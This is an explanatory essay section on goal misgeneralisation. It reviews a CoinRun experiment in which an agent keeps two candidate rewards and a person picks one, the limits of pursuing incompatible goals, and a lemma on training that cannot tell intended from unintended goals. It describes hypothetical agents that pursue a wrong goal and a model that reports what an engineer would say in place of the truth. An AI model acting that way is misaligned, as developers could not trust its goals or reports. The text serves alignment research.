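An agent could also keep several goals that fit its training and ask a person to choose between them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent first trained with the coin at the end of the level, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward. The algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

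One version of the agent tried to maximise the average of the two rewards. Another let a person choose the correct reward by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then practised in the new levels using the chosen reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
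| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that blindly moved right, so it probably got most of its coins by accident. The method helped, but its agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. The method's advantage may also come partly from the agent's practice in the new kind of level. And since the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how it produced two such convenient candidates.

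Pursuing both goals works only when they are compatible. A robot with one parcel can't leave it at both the desk and the red door. If it gives each candidate goal a weight of one half, both destinations score 0.5 and the robot goes to the nearer one. It would do better to stop and ask. The CoinRun agent that asked when uncertain about its next move seldom did so as it ran past the coin, so disagreement between candidate goals may be a better reason to ask. But asking when the candidates disagree works only if they include the intended goal.

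### When training cannot separate two goals

Even perfectly correct feedback may not guarantee the intended goal if training contains no distinguishing levels. Friedl and colleagues' lemma of June 2026 covers this case, and the theorem about average reward extends the concern to training with a few distinguishing levels.

The "impossibility" in the paper's title concerns what developers can be certain of. The lemma depends on the training method being indifferent between agents that perform equally well, which the researchers define as meaning that it may produce any of them "for all the developers know". Under that definition, a method might reliably lead to the desk and still count as indifferent because nobody has established that it does.

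The paper is mainly about honesty, specifically how to train an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. Its theorem about honesty generalises the example of the model that learns to label code from an engineer's verdicts, and applies whenever evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The researchers also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, which may not hold for very advanced systems.

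This result does not contradict the guarantee for minimax regret, because that guarantee assumes the reward is correct on every level the adversary chooses. Suppose the adversary finds a program with a bug too subtle for the human engineer to notice. An agent trying to say whether the code is correct would answer differently from one trying to say what the engineer would say, but the engineer will reward the wrong answer, so searching for difficult cases can strengthen the wrong goal.

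Developers can still add situations that separate the goals, provided they can judge the results, or look for training methods with a helpful inductive bias. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which responds to a different theorem, rejects the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. It gives the example of an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. The agent has probably learned something general about theft, so a goal that favours leaving the snake is more likely than one that favours stealing it.

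Such a bias makes some wrong goals less likely without ruling them out. To rely on it, developers would need to measure it, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* does for simple mazes. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal activity, to provide feedback. This could help because two agents that act identically in every training situation may still differ internally.
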